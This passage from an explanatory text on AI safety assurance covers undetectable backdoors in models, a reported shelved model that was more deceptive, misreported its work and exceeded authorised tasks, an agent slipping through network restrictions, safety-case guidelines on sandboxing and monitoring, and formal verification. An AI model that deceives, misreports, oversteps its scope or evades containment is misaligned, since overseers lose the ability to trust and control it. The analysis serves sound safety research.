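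A person who could inspect the weights might notice the signature component. The second construction withstands such inspection and applies to random Fourier features, the method that earned Rahimi and Recht their award in 2017. The contractor draws the method's random numbers from a subtly rigged distribution. No efficient test can then distinguish the resulting model from an honestly trained one, even with access to all the weights and training data. This proof rests on a stronger assumption, that a problem called continuous learning with errors is hard. The problem is related to the lattice problems behind some newer ciphers.

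In *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (2024), Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues later built backdoors that a defender cannot trigger even with access to the model's weights. Each of these results requires someone to plant the backdoor, so they do not suggest that ordinary training creates one. They also do not rule out defences that work without finding the backdoor, such as supervising the training. But a developer cannot claim that tests of a finished model, however many, exclude a deliberately hidden behaviour.

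### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

Tests are much better at showing that a model is unacceptable than at showing that it is acceptable, because a few clear failures are enough to reject it. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and did not always disclose accurately what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and reporting its work.

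NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that Jain also said the model was less prone to "model laziness", such as giving up when a task became hard. This improvement and the failures may be connected, since an agent that persists through obstacles has more chances to push past one it should have respected. A reward for finished tasks would favour persistence whether or not the agent should respect the obstacle.

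OpenAI rejected the model on the evidence of its behaviour, even though this delayed a product. None of its stated reasons concerned the loss or whether training had converged. However, The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the original press report did not name the two evaluations on which the model did worse. Without the scores, the number of tests and the pass mark, outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short, or whether GPT-6 Astra passed comfortably.

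Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI hopes to put the same base model through further reinforcement learning. If engineers use the tests the model failed to guide that training, the next version will need new tests.

### Safety cases for training

On the day of the Astra announcement, OpenAI published guidelines on what a developer should show before training continues. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. They can combine proofs, test results and expert judgement, so they suit a system for which no single kind of evidence is enough.

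OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* extends the idea to training, because an agent can do damage before anyone releases it. OpenAI wants structured safety documentation before any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult. The technical part covers three layers, which The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes:

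- *Alignment training.* Developers should repair training tasks that reward cheating and track whether models recognise tests. Automated graders should not see a model's written reasoning, because training on it could teach the model to hide its intentions.
- *Containment.* Agents should run in sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments. Teams should keep attacking these to find gaps and store the agents' records where nobody can alter them.
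- *Monitoring.* A live system should detect misaligned actions, alert a person on call and pause the run automatically if necessary.

卜 gives more detail on the organisational part in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. A colleague who did not help write the safety case looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent, to which the training team must respond. The head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist each have a veto. If someone discovers a new problem that could invalidate the argument, the company must be ready to pause every affected run. After a serious incident, it should investigate the cause and publish its findings.

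Some of these measures are easy to audit. An inspector can check that a run stopped when nobody answered an alert, or that a dissent exists. It is harder to show that the measures make the run safe enough. Suppose containment stops 99% of escape attempts and monitoring catches 90% of the rest. If the failures are independent, 0.1% of attempts succeed unnoticed. But if the skills that get an agent out of the sandbox also help it deceive the monitor, the figure could be as high as 1%. A safety case would have to justify the choice between these figures, and so far the guidelines give no numerical limit for either.

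The guidelines also leave out deployment. OpenAI's later statement, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), describes safety reviews at each stage from research to public release, and says the company relies more on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment. Mowshowitz welcomes the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wants an attempted violation to count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. That seems right, because a blocked attempt is evidence about the model, and a developer who counts only successful attempts may be measuring how well the sandbox works.

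### Proofs that depend on a model of the world

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set a more ambitious goal. They argue that high-stakes AI systems should come with quantitative guarantees, and propose three components:

1. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
2. A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
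3. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may also be of a bound on the probability of failure.

For the power grids in an earlier section, the power flow equations are the world model, the line and voltage limits are the specification, and αβ-CROWN is the verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues hope to extend this approach to systems that act in much less orderly surroundings.

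Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that no adequate formal model exists for most of the dangers people worry about. A proof applies to the world only as far as its model is accurate. Nobody has a precise enough model of a human body or a society, or could measure the starting state in enough detail to use one. Models of computer systems can also be inaccurate. In September 2026, one of OpenAI's agents got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. Even a correct proof of containment would not have stopped the agent if the proof relied on a network model that omitted this gap.

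One reply is that the world model need not be complete, as long as it allows a range of outcomes wide enough to include the true one. Such caution can replace knowledge only up to a point, because too wide a range can rule out useful actions. Suppose a drug's effect equals the dose times the patient's sensitivity, and must never exceed 3. If sensitivity can be anything from 0.5 to 2, a dose of up to 1.5 is provably safe. If we know only that sensitivity is below 100, the largest provably safe dose is 0.03, which may be too small to treat the patient.

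Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest comparing the world model's predictions with what happens, and switching to a safe fallback when the two diverge. This helps if the first signs of a mismatch are harmless, but not if the first sign is an irreversible accident. They expect AI systems to help write the models and specifications, which people would then review. Recent progress in machine-written proofs makes the verifier more plausible than it was in 2024. That progress helps less with the world model, because a proof assistant can't check whether a definition matches reality.

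The most convincing reply is to restrict the guarantee to narrow systems whose surroundings are well understood. For an agent that repairs programs, "no network traffic leaves this sandbox" can be written as a formula, and engineers can try to prove it for the sandbox's software, assuming that the hardware works as specified. An agent in a sandbox that met this condition could not contact an outside server, but it could still delete a failing test instead of repairing the program.
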